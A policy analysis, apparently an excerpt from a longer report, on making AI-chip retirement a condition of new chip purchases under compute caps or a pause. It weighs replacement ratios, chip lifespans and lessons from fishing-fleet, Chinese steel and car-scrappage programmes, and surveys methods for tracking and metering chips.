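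| Sells it abroad | No | Yes, outside the national cap | Only if the buyer agrees |
| Moves it from training to inference | Yes | Yes, by renting it | Within hours, by changing the software |
| Stores it | Not until it is reconnected | Yes, after a sale | Within days or weeks |

Moving old chips to inference can increase training capacity. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 A100s and serves its customers with 100,000 H100s. If it swaps the two fleets, it retires every A100 from training and more than triples its training capacity. Its customers would get slower service, but the developer could fix that by buying inference chips, which a rule about training wouldn't cover.

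Exports could similarly undermine a national scheme. If an American regulator accepted a sale abroad as retirement, the sale would lower American capacity and raise capacity abroad by the same amount. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the investment research firm Alpine Macro calls Chinese demand for AI chips "insatiable" and expects a black market to supply what official channels don't.

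Storing older chips suits a short pause, because their owner can use them again afterwards. But a country that decided to break the pause could have the stored chips running within weeks. If the aim is to lower the world's training capacity permanently, only destroying chips or irreversibly disabling them should count as retirement.

### What a government might want from it

One possible aim is to shrink total capacity. Even when a cap limits how much training developers do, spare chips matter if somebody breaks the rules. In Plan A, the two countries pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute would keep growing during the pause even if both sides complied. A country that secretly resumed training would then catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other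 less time to react.

Suppose a forbidden training run would take ten months on a tenth of a country's chips when the pause begins. If the stock doubles every year, a run using a tenth of the stock would take five months if started a year later and two and a half months if started two years later. In the model used by *Agreements Have a Clock*, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile until about month 32, short of the 60 months Plan A needs, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

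That is a good argument for limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, but a weaker one for retiring old chips, which matters far less than limiting new ones. If the stock doubles every year, chips more than three years old make up at most an eighth of it, and a smaller share of its computing power because they are slower. Plan A's cap would let the production of compute grow fourfold a year. If the stock grew at that rate, chips over three years old would make up less than a sixty-fourth of the total, and growth would replace their computing power within a few days.

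Retirement makes more sense when old chips lack the hardware to record their use. If a regulator can meter only new chips, computing done on old ones can escape the cap, and the amount depends on how many old chips remain. A trade-in rule would phase them out at whatever pace owners bought new hardware.

Governments could also have inspectors monitor old chips instead of scrapping them. *Introducing Plan A* describes how governments would trace chips through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC, then move them to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips. Monitoring would avoid wasting working hardware, but the technology for it would take another one to two years to prepare.

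In a stock of 10 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The untraced chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered them would need a large and visible power supply. A trade-in rule might still uncover some of them. If owners could exchange undeclared chips for the right to buy new ones, without a penalty, they would have a reason to come forward that an inspection doesn't provide.

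Retirement adds the least to the remaining aim, which is to ration new chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that rations them directly, in which governments track production closely so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. Large clusters of existing chips move into those data centres, where their owners may keep running today's models. Rationing by trade-in would instead give new chips to whoever already has old ones. This allocates chips by past use, so a startup that owned none would get none unless it could buy other companies' old chips. Auctioning permits for new chips would ration them with less trouble.

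### When a cap already limits use

If a cap on use is binding, scrapping chips doesn't reduce total training unless the regulator also cancels permits. European governments faced this problem when they began closing coal plants that were already under the EU's carbon cap.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 tonnes and one coal plant emits 100 of them. When the government closes the plant, the owner sells its 100 permits, and the buyers emit the 100 tonnes instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another. If the government cancels 100 permits at the same time, total emissions fall to 900 tonnes.

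Since 2018, EU law has allowed a country that closes a power station through its own policy to cancel permits it would otherwise have auctioned, up to an amount based on the plant's average emissions over the previous five years. Germany's 2020 coal phase-out law commits the government to doing this, except where the EU's market stability reserve has already absorbed the spare permits. The reserve holds permits back from auction when companies have a large surplus, and since 2023 the EU has cancelled permits in the reserve above a limit. The waterbed effect is therefore weaker in Europe than in the simple example, and how much weaker depends on the surplus at the time of each closure.

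Scrapping older chips need not reduce total training when a cap is the limit. Suppose a cap allows 1,000 units of training and the country's chips could perform 1,500. If a developer scraps chips that did 100 units and sells the permits, the buyer can move some inference chips to training, and the total stays at 1,000. But if the country's chips could perform only 800 units, the supply of chips would be the limit, and scrapping some would reduce training even if every permit stayed valid.

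A regulator that cancelled permits would also have to decide how many. Europe's five-year average works for a coal plant with fairly steady output. For a developer whose use has doubled every year, the five-year average would be only 39% of the latest year's use, so most of the permits would not be cancelled. The latest year would be a better basis for compute.

A compute regulator would do better to cancel permits from its next auction than to cancel the developer's own. In the EU, the government gives up auction revenue when permits are cancelled, and the company can still sell the permits it holds. If a compute regulator instead cancelled 100 of the developer's permits, worth $10 million each, the developer would lose $1 billion by retiring its old chips, so it would keep them running. The European carbon market has had a similar problem with free permits, which a plant stops receiving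 when it closes.

### How many new chips for each old one

A capacity limit restricts the hardware itself, so retiring older chips does change the total. The size of the change depends on the replacement ratio, which is the amount of old capacity an owner must retire for each unit of new capacity.

In NVIDIA's versions for large servers, an A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit training and draws up to 400 watts. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts. The table shows what the owner of 100,000 A100s could install in their place.

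| Replacement rule | H100s allowed | Capacity compared with before | Maximum power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new chip for each old chip | 100,000 | 3.2 times | 70 megawatts |
| Equal power | 57,100 | 1.8 times | 40 megawatts |
| Equal capacity | 31,500 | Unchanged | 22 megawatts |
| 1.25 units retired for each new unit | 25,200 | 0.8 times | 18 megawatts |

A one-for-one rule would let training capacity more than triple, though it sounds strict and would be easy to explain to voters. If the next generation of chips brought the same improvement, two rounds of replacement would raise capacity about tenfold. The equal-power rule would slow growth without stopping it, and might appeal to a town worried about its electricity supply. Only the last two rules in the table keep training capacity from rising.

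Even an equal-capacity rule could allow some growth in capacity, because the A100 has no equivalent of the H100's faster 8-bit mode. If developers could train entirely in 8 bits, the 31,500 new chips could do twice as many operations as the A100s they replaced. The rule would also need a separate official ratio for each version of a chip. The expansion-card version of the H100 has a peak of about 756 trillion FLOP/s, so an owner could install roughly 41,300 of those.

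Requiring companies to retire an equal amount of older capacity for every new chip would cap total capacity at its level on the day the rule began. Companies would rush to buy chips before that day, much as they would rush to train models before a cap on compute use.

If owners could sell each other credit for retiring chips, the least useful chips would be retired first, whoever owned them. Suppose an H100 would earn $9,500 more over its life than it costs to buy and run. Its buyer needs to retire about 3.2 A100s and would pay up to about $3,000 for each. An owner whose A100 would earn only $1,000 more before being scrapped would sell, while an owner whose A100 would earn $5,000 more would keep it. This is the usual argument for trade, and it applies better to retiring chips than to using compute, because scrapping an A100 removes the same capacity wherever it is.

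### How long owners keep chips anyway

If owners were about to scrap their older chips anyway, a rule requiring them to do so only limits what replaces those chips. The rule's effect therefore depends on how long AI chips last and how long they are worth running.

AI chips can physically last quite a long time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Technicians can fix many of these faults, so the share that fail for good is probably lower. Ma reports that, according to Alpine Macro's note, Google still fully uses some of its own AI chips after seven or eight years, and software has made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at launch.

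There is more disagreement about how long a chip stays profitable. Big technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened this period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are far too long, and estimates that they will let large technology companies understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

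*AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agrees with Burry. It argues that there are too few buyers for the old chips that frontier developers will discard, and cites falling rental prices. An H100 once rented for more than $8 an hour, but on 17 December 2025 it rented for $2.10 and an A100 for $1.35. The post says these rates barely exceed the cost of running the chips, and that an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work is worth.

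That last condition looked far from being met at those prices. If an A100 draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 8 cents an hour, against $1.35 in rent. Space, staff and networking add to that, but those costs would have to be very high before the owner switched the chip off.

A shortage of power is the better reason to expect early retirement, since a data centre that can't get more electricity has to remove old chips to make room for new ones. But at the December prices, a megawatt of A100s (2,500 chips, counting only the chips' own power) earned $3,375 an hour, and a megawatt of H100s (about 1,430 chips) earned $3,000. Counting the power of the whole server, the two earned roughly the same. An owner short of power had no reason to replace A100s with H100s at those prices, although chips newer than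 the H100 could change that. Princeton CITP cites an index on which Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient.

If Anyone Builds It, a website that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has published a draft treaty. The treaty's commentary presumes that governments will approve chip sales within member countries, partly because chips typically last only a few years and so affect a country's capacity only briefly. If Google's experience is typical, the effect lasts about twice that long.

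The effect of a retirement condition depends more on how fast the industry grows than on exactly how long chips last. In a fast-growing industry, the condition mostly limits purchases of new chips. If chips last six years and the industry stays the same size, about a sixth of the stock wears out each year, and owners could meet an equal-capacity rule almost entirely with chips they were going to scrap anyway. If sales instead double every year, the chips wearing out in a given year number only a sixty-fourth of that year's sales. The same rule would then block more than 98% of purchases unless owners scrapped chips with years of use left.

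### Why rules on new chips keep old ones running

Regulating only new chips can keep old ones in use for longer. Many proposals still exempt old chips because it is easier to put a meter in a chip at the factory than to find one that has already been sold.

The economist Howard Gruenspecht explained why in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), a paper on American emission standards for cars. The standards applied only to new models and made them more expensive, so drivers kept their old cars longer. Because old cars polluted much more, a stricter standard could increase total pollution for several years before reducing it.

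Suppose a new chip costs $7,500 a year to own and run and does three units of work. Competition then sets the price of a unit at $2,500. An old chip does one unit of work and costs $2,700 a year to keep running, so its owner scraps it. Now the government requires a monitoring system that adds $1,500 a year to the cost of each new chip. The price of a unit rises to $3,000, so the old chip's owner makes $300 a year by keeping it running. The rule has raised the share of computing done on chips without monitoring.

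The government could prevent this by charging for old chips too. If the charge were $500 per unit of work on every chip, new chips would again set the price at $3,000, but the old chip would cost $3,200 to run and would be retired as before. Alternatively, the government could require anyone adding a new chip to retire old ones, which would counteract the Gruenspecht effect directly.

However, a retirement condition has a smaller version of the same flaw. If owners can exchange an old chip for the right to add a new one, they have a reason to keep it after it stops earning money, in case that right becomes more valuable. They would also try to turn in dead chips. If 5% of the 100,000 A100s had already failed and the regulator accepted them, their owners could add nearly 1,600 H100s without giving up any working capacity. The regulator could test each chip before giving credit for it, and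 could reduce the credit by a fifth each year so that owners don't gain by waiting.

### The hardwired pause

The most ambitious plan for retiring AI chips is a "hardwired pause," which more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed in a working paper in early October 2026, Nautilus reports. Factories would have to stop making chips that can train frontier models, but could make inference-only chips instead. Owners would then phase out their old chips. The plan does not use a market, and the pause would last perhaps ten years.

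Three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, have summarised the plan for newspapers. The Spanish version, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, explains that the old chips would be retired only once production of their replacements was under way. Customers could therefore keep using existing models throughout. Retiring the old chips is meant to prevent anyone from using them to restart the race. If nobody phased them out and 9% failed for good each year, about 39% would still work after ten years.

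An inference-only chip omits or restricts operations that training needs. Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests. *Hardwired*, an article on the Toronto company Taalas, describes an extreme version that already exists, a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, etched into its transistors. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody outside the company had published tests of these figures when the article appeared.

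Llama 3.1 8B is small, with only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a model with 500 billion would need more than 60 such chips working together. These chips also lose their value when a better model comes out, which is the main reason few companies want them today. A pause would remove that drawback, since no better model would come out.

Inference-only chips could still help make models more capable. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, so a company could produce training data on a large fleet of legal chips and train on it with a small hidden fleet. A chip with fixed weights would make this harder, because it can't run the new model as training updates it. Taalas's chip has room for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a finished model, so even its behaviour isn't completely fixed. A chip that can run any model but can't train one would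 leave a much larger loophole.

The plan depends on the supply of chips being easy to restrict. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, uses the same fact to argue against allocating compute at all, because a country can hide a data centre much more easily than a chip factory. That is a reasonable objection to a permit scheme that relies on finding secret training, but a ban on new training chips doesn't deal with the chips people already own. Fithian answers that these existing chips leave long paper trails, because businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct its cost.

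Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a complete enough census of existing chips. They also warn that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for it, and that the developers of today's leading models could become monopolists because nobody could train a competitor. The plan assumes that both countries want to pause if each can check on the other. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for some time, but the researchers didn't study that case as a way to pause for ten years.

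The plan in If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* would also end the production of AI chips but would let owners keep existing ones under monitoring. This is cheaper than replacing them and works sooner, because it doesn't require a new kind of chip. The hardwired plan needs the same monitoring during the transition, but has an advantage afterward. If the agreement collapses in the eighth year, a country with monitored training chips can resume training within weeks, while one with only inference chips has to build new training chips first.

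The hardwired pause leaves one possible role for tradable permits. The researchers suggest that training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for declared and transparent research. Such a site would have a known number of chips and more requests than it could meet, so permits for its machine time could work much like Google's internal auctions. Whether users should be allowed to trade the permits is a separate question, because a market would favour profitable research over more deserving work that earns less.

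### Poorer users, waste and compensation

Universities, small companies and users in poorer countries can often afford only older chips, so retiring those chips could hurt people who contribute little to the danger. *Carbon Connect* (2024), a paper on sustainable computing, argues for AI models that run on a wide range of hardware, partly so that people short of money can replace their equipment less often.

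Rental prices suggest that the loss would be smaller than it looks for heavy users. At the December 2025 rates, an A100 was cheaper by the hour than an H100 but cost about twice as much for the same work. An hour on an A100 cost $1.35, while the same amount of arithmetic on an H100 took about 19 minutes and cost 66 cents. A student who needs one chip for an afternoon of experiments would miss the A100, but a university that trains models around the clock would save money by switching if it could rent H100s at that price. It might not be able to, because a rule that held total capacity constant while demand grew would drive up the rent on every chip, and universities have less money than frontier developers.

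The simplest remedy is to exempt small owners. If the condition applied only to companies with more than, say, 10,000 chips, it would affect few universities. But large companies shouldn't be able to meet the condition by giving their old chips to exempt users, because the chips would still be in service. They could instead donate machine time on new chips, which would help the universities without keeping the old chips in use.

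Destroying equipment that works is also wasteful. Making chips takes energy, water and rare materials, and *Carbon Connect* counts slower replacement as an environmental gain. But newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity. If 31,500 H100s replaced 100,000 A100s at equal capacity, the chips' maximum power would fall by 18 megawatts, or about 157 gigawatt-hours over a year at full load. The equal-power rule would save no electricity, and one-for-one replacement would raise consumption by three-quarters. Retirement therefore benefits the environment only if the replacement ratio is strict and the electricity saved outweighs the harm from manufacturing the new chips.

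To avoid the waste, a regulator could count an older chip as retired if it ran only inference and was monitored. The owner would keep earning money from the chip, but the regulator would have to watch it for years to make sure it didn't go back to training, and would have to stop the owner from moving better chips into training in its place.

Owners would want compensation for the chips they gave up. Under a retirement condition, the right to install new chips is that compensation, and a company that thinks the exchange is not worth it can keep its old hardware. An order to phase out every training-capable chip, as in the hardwired pause, gives owners no such choice. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, though the government could argue that it was removing a danger and owed nothing.

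The argument over chip lifetimes would then become one over compensation. A chip that cost $30,000 three years ago is worth $15,000 in the accounts of a company that spreads the cost over six years, $12,000 if it chose five, and nothing if it chose three. Paying book value would therefore give the most to companies that assumed the longest lifetimes. A government could instead pay the resale price from before it announced the plan, but the researchers' inference-only chips would take years to arrive, and by then the old chips would have lost much of that value. Paying owners when they hand in each chip, at a price that falls on a published schedule, would cost the public less and encourage owners to hand chips in sooner.

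## Results where retiring old equipment was a condition

Governments have required owners of fishing boats and steel furnaces to give up old equipment before adding new, and have paid drivers and companies to scrap old cars. The success of these programmes depends largely on how many retirements were additional, meaning that the equipment would have kept working without the programme.

Suppose a company may install 100 units of new capacity if it retires 100 old ones. If 40 of the old units were already idle, working capacity rises from 60 units to 100, although the official total stays the same. To keep working capacity level, the regulator would have to require the company to retire about 167 old units for every 100 new ones. Scrapping a machine with one year left also prevents much less work than scrapping one with five years left.

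### Boats that caught more

In 1969 Canada's Davis Plan limited who could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia. Fishers who had caught more than 4,500 kilograms of pink or chum salmon in the 1967–68 season, or the equivalent in other species, received a licence they could sell when they retired, according to Hakai Magazine's *Fishery Closures and the Ghosts of Past Mistakes*. Those who had caught less got a licence that ended with their retirement.

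At first, an owner could replace a licensed boat with one of any size. The government soon required ton-for-ton replacement, but owners could still combine the tonnage of several small boats. If an owner gave up six 10-ton gillnet boats and built one 60-ton purse seiner, total tonnage stayed the same, but the new boat could usually catch more. The government later restricted such combinations.

By the 1980s the province's whole commercial fleet had shrunk by 1,000 boats, or about 13%, to 6,700, but it contained more capital. Owners who may not add boats spend more on each one, which economists call capital stuffing. The figures can't show how much the fleet would have grown without the plan.

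Jarrett, in *Initial Allocation of Unitisation (Boat/Engine Units) as Harvesting Rights*, calls the Northern Prawn Fishery Australia's most valuable nationally managed fishery. From 1984, each trawler there needed one unit for the right to fish and more units in proportion to its hull size and engine power. Owners who replaced a boat had to surrender some of these units.

An earlier replacement policy had left the fleet a lot of room to grow. Around 1980 the fleet needed to catch about 16,000 tonnes of prawns a year to break even. If owners had taken full advantage of the policy announced in July 1980, the break-even catch would have risen to 20,000 tonnes.

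The fleet shrank from roughly 300 boats in the early 1980s to about 130 in 1993. The replacement rule doesn't account for the whole decline, because a buyback removed many units and the managers then cut the remaining ones by about 30%. Crews on the boats that stayed also became better at finding prawns. Robins, Wang and Die estimated in 1998 that satellite navigation and a plotter, neither of which used up any units, let a boat catch about 12% more after three years of use.

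In 2000 the managers switched to units based on net size. They still had to track improvements that the units didn't capture. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the data and the model used to track them.

A strict replacement ratio can also keep old boats at sea. The Moreton Bay prawn fishery in Queensland applied a two-for-one replacement rule to its smaller trawlers. Innes, Kienzle and colleagues (2017) report in *Impact of reducing investment disincentives on the sustainability of the Moreton Bay* that the industry wanted to abolish the rule to encourage investment in larger boats. The fishery was in poor financial shape, and managers feared that removing the rule would increase total fishing, even though a separate cap limited the fleet's capacity units.

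Since 2003, the European Union has let a member country add a fishing boat only if the country removes at least as much capacity, measured in both tonnage and engine power. If an owner scraps a boat with public money, nobody may replace that capacity.

Registered capacity has fallen, but the fleet's ability to catch fish has fallen much less, if at all. In 2009 the European Commission estimated that capacity had been shrinking by about 2% a year while better technology added 2% to 3%. The official engine figures are also unreliable. For a study the Commission published in 2019, inspectors checked 68 boats and found signs of understated power on about half.

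### When owners expect a buyback

A government can also pay owners to retire equipment, rather than making retirement a condition of something else. In *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*, Munro and Sumaila (2002) estimated that fisheries subsidies in the North Atlantic, which include payments to scrap boats, came to $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Supporters say these buybacks remove boats that would otherwise overfish. Critics reply that fishing capacity gradually returns as the remaining fishers earn more and invest in their boats.

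*Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) argues that owners who expect a buyback may invest more before it starts. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and will earn $950,000 over its life, so nobody would build it. If there is a one-in-five chance that the government will pay $400,000 to retire the boat at the end of that life, the expected payment is $80,000, which makes the boat profitable. The government could then end up paying to retire a boat that was built only because its owner hoped for a buyback.

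Boat owners respond to the prospect of government funding. In Norway, they dropped a preliminary plan to finance their own buyback after learning that the government was willing to use public money.

*Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, a later paper by Clark, Munro and Sumaila, concludes that governments can't rely on catch shares to remove the problem completely. A compute regulator should therefore not assume that tradable permits would stop companies from buying chips in the hope of compensation.

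### China's trade in closed furnaces

The largest test of a retirement condition is in China's steel industry, where companies could trade credit for closures. In 2014 the government began requiring companies to retire 1.25 tonnes of yearly capacity for each new tonne in regions with severe air pollution, and 1 tonne elsewhere, according to Caixin's *China's new steel rules test limits of industrial decarbonization* (2026). The 2021 edition of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's steel replacement rules, *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法*, set the ratios at 1.5 in sensitive regions and 1.25 elsewhere. The previous edition had required 1.25 in sensitive regions, and elsewhere had required companies to retire more capacity than they built without specifying a ratio.

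Mysteel's *China's steel 'capacity swaps' scheme halted pending new guidelines* (2024) explains that a steelmaker could close its own furnaces or buy the right to count another company's closures. Officials used a table to convert furnace sizes into tonnes of annual capacity. A blast furnace of 600 cubic metres counted as 700,000 tonnes, and one of 1,280 cubic metres counted as 1.18 million. At a ratio of 1.5 tonnes closed for each tonne built, the larger furnace required closures of 1.77 million tonnes. A company that closed three of the smaller furnaces to build it would have 330,000 tonnes of closures left over for another project.

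In an analysis for the data company S&P Global, Zhang (2024) found that the country's capacity had grown, even though each new plant was supposed to keep it level or reduce it.

| January 2021 to August 2024 | New capacity (million tonnes a year) | Closed capacity (million tonnes a year) | Closed per new tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 142.9 | 129.2 | 0.90 |
| Steel | 152.8 | 133.2 | 0.87 |

The rules allowed exceptions, such as a 1:1 ratio for replacing one electric furnace with another, and some projects could follow older rules, but these exceptions can't explain a ratio below one. Zhang attributes the growth since 2019 to new plants that produced much more than the old ones, and to "replaced" plants that had stopped working long before. Capacity was also hard to measure, because industry sources said many mills could produce up to 150% of their designed capacity.

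China's industry ministry suspended new steel capacity replacement plans on 23 August 2024. Kallanish's *China halts approval of new steel projects* reports that the ministry said the scheme had helped to modernise the industry but was poorly implemented and supervised. Any region that kept announcing plans would be treated as adding capacity illegally, according to SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT suspends steel capacity replacement* (2024). Companies already planned to open another 201 million tonnes of capacity by the end of 2026, though people in the industry doubted that all of it would be built.

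In May 2026 the ministry issued new rules to target idle, split and repeatedly traded closure rights, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026). The general ratio is now 1.5 everywhere, or 1.25 for genuine mergers. MIIT's *钢铁行业产能置换实施办法* (2026) also ends trade in closures between separate companies after two years, so a company will then have to merge with another to get its capacity.

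Replacement plans now expire if construction hasn't started within 24 months. The ministry explained in *提升产能治理精准化水平，加快促进钢铁行业减量提质* (中国电子报, 2026) that many companies had announced plans but never started building, and that leaving those plans in force would undermine the stricter ratios. The ministry also closed a loophole by denying the merger discount to companies that split up their own workshops and then merged them again.

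The new test for idle plants has a weakness because it measures a company's furnaces as a group. It excludes them if the whole group used less than 25% of its capacity, or ran for fewer than 90 days a year, two years in a row. A company with ten equal furnaces could run three at full capacity, pass the test at 30%, and then offer the seven idle furnaces as retirements.

It is too early to judge the new rules. Caixin reports that no company had announced an entirely new replacement plan almost a month after they took effect, but steelmakers also had little reason to build while demand was weak. A trader quoted in SteelOrbis' *China's MIIT issues more strict capacity replacement policy for steel industry* (2026) expected mills to keep setting production according to the market.

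### Scrapping cars for credits and cash

In 1993 the Los Angeles air regulator, which also ran the RECLAIM market, adopted Rule 1610. It let companies buy and scrap cars built before 1982 and use the pollution credits instead of reducing some of their own emissions. The regulator based the credits on its estimate of how much each old car would have polluted over three more years, not on a ratio of old cars to new ones.

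Companies scrapped more than 20,000 cars. In *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (1999), Drury and colleagues reported that drivers in the region already scrapped or abandoned 100,000 to 200,000 old cars a year, so a company could easily buy cars that would soon have been off the road anyway. If a car had only one year left, two-thirds of its three-year credit represented no reduction in pollution, but the company could still use the full credit to pollute. Some scrapyards also crushed the car bodies and sold the engines. It is unknown how many of the scrapped cars would otherwise have stayed in use.

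The American "cash for clunkers" programme of 2009 paid buyers $3,500 or $4,500 towards one more fuel-efficient new car for each old car they handed in. Buyers made about 680,000 such exchanges in July and August, at a cost of roughly $2.85 billion.

Mian and Sufi (2012) compared car sales in cities with many eligible cars and cities with few. They estimated that the programme led to about 370,000 additional sales in those two months, so around 45% of the exchanges would have happened anyway. The government paid about $7,700 for each additional sale. Most of these additional sales would otherwise have happened soon afterwards. Sales then fell below normal, and by March 2010 the shortfall had almost cancelled the gain.

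Mian and Sufi measured car purchases, so their result doesn't show how many old cars would otherwise have stayed on the road. Dealers normally resell many of the cars they take as trade-ins, but this programme required them to destroy the engines. Someone who would have bought a new car anyway could therefore still have added a retirement.

### Upgrading old data centres

The closest precedent for chips would be a government that approved a new data centre only if its owner closed an old one. Neither Beijing nor Singapore is known to have made this a general condition, but Chinese policy has moved towards it.

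Beijing judges data centres partly by their power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 2.0 means that half the power goes to cooling and other overheads. In January 2021 the city published a draft policy to phase out data centres with a PUE above 2.0, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021). The draft would have converted older data centres in two central districts into edge facilities, which are small sites close to their users.

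The city's plan for 2024 to 2027 relies more on incentives. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案* covers existing data centres that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. It encourages those with a PUE above 1.35 to upgrade or become AI computing centres. A site can receive either up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent saved by upgrading or support for conversion, but not both.

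Upgrading an old data centre can increase its computing power. If a site draws 10 megawatts, lowering its PUE from 2.0 to 1.35 raises the power available to its computers from 5 megawatts to 7.4. The owner could then run 48% more of the same chips without drawing more electricity. That suits a city trying to save energy while expanding AI, but it would work against a limit on training.

China's national guidance comes closer to a retirement condition. It encourages local governments to link the addition of data centres to the removal of existing ones, and to replace small, inefficient data centres with larger ones. Under the guidance, cities that use less than half of their existing rack space should generally not plan new large data centres. No results from this guidance are known.

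Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres in 2019. When it resumed approvals in 2022, it chose among applicants partly on energy efficiency but didn't require them to close an old site. In 2024 it began encouraging upgrades at older sites and planned at least 300 megawatts of new capacity.

### Paying for what would have gone anyway

Companies would have good reason to hand in chips that were broken, idle or about to become unprofitable. Chips age faster than furnaces, so at any time a larger share of them are close to retirement. Rapid growth reduces this problem, because a company that wants to double its capacity would soon run out of chips it was going to scrap anyway.

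Cash for clunkers required that a car be drivable and that the same owner had registered and insured it for the past year. A regulator could require similar proof for chips, and data centres keep better records of use than car owners do. But a minimum period of use like the 90 days in China's steel rules would be cheap to fake. Running an A100 that draws one kilowatt for 90 days costs about $173 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the right to count its retirement sells for up to $3,000, as in the earlier example, an owner could run pointless computation at full power for two years, spend about $1,400 on electricity, and still profit.

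The regulator therefore needs more than proof that a chip was switched on. It could ask for proof of useful work, such as payments from unrelated customers, and give less credit for a chip that did little. It should also exclude chips bought after the government announced the programme. China's steel rules similarly relied on a list of furnaces that provincial governments and the national agency overseeing state-owned companies had submitted in 2016, though the rules also accepted furnaces legally built later.

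### Replacing old units with stronger ones

This failure is more likely with chips than with boats or furnaces because each new generation of chips is much faster than the last. Satellite navigation and a plotter added about 12% to a prawn trawler's catch, while the H100's peak rate in 16-bit training is more than three times the A100's. Measuring capacity in FLOP/s accounts for that difference, but some of the problems British Columbia had when it counted tons would remain.

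Suppose 400 small laboratories each retire eight A100s and sell their retirement credits to one developer. The developer can then install about 1,000 H100s. Total peak capacity hasn't changed, but capacity that was spread across 400 sites is now in a single cluster that can train a much larger model. A regulator could prevent this by barring small owners from selling credits to the largest developers. China's steel rules similarly forbid companies from moving capacity into the most polluted regions from elsewhere.

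A higher replacement ratio can also allow for improvements that the official rating misses. If a new steel mill produces 150% of its rating and the old one produced 100%, a ratio of 1.5 offsets the difference. Chips would need a higher ratio if better software doubled or tripled their useful speed after installation. Regular retesting would be more accurate than setting a very high ratio in advance. A very high ratio could also lead owners to keep old chips running, much as Moreton Bay's rule discouraged owners from replacing old trawlers.

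### When old equipment keeps working elsewhere

In 1996 Canada again tried to shrink British Columbia's salmon fleet, spending C$80 million to buy back licences, and it ran another buyback in 1998. Both programmes retired the licences but not the boats, according to Muse's *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (1999). Owners could therefore use the boats in any other fishery for which they had a licence. Until 2004 the European Union subsidised the permanent transfer of fishing boats to other countries. After China outlawed many induction furnaces in 2017, some went to steelmakers in Southeast Asia.

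Chips are much easier to move than furnaces, and a buyer abroad may pay far more for a working chip than a scrapyard would. The most useful safeguard in the earlier programmes was to destroy the equipment's essential component. Under cash for clunkers, dealers replaced the engine oil with a sodium silicate solution and ran the engine until it seized, which prevented the engine sales that had undermined Rule 1610. China's steel rules require companies to dismantle the old furnace before the new one starts production, so that nobody can restart the old one.

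A chip rule could likewise require owners to destroy the processor and its memory before they switch on the replacement. Shredding a chip is far simpler than demolishing a blast furnace, but an inspector would first have to test the chip and record its serial number, because the shredded remains would not show whether it had worked.

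## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

A cap on training works only if a regulator can tell when someone exceeds it. The regulator has to know where the chips are, how much they run and whether their work counts as training. No available method provides all three pieces of information.

| Method | Where are the chips? | How much do they run? | Are they training? | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
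| Chip register and sales records | Yes, if owners report honestly | No | No | Companies hold sales records, but no complete register is known |
| Cloud billing data | Only rented chips | In chip-hours | No | In daily use by providers |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes, at known sites | Roughly, from power use | Only with access to logs and code | Could start at once |
| Monitors on network cables | No | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can re-run the work | Draft designs |
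| Meters and licences built into chips | Only with extra features | Yes | Only with extra features | In research |

### Finding the chips

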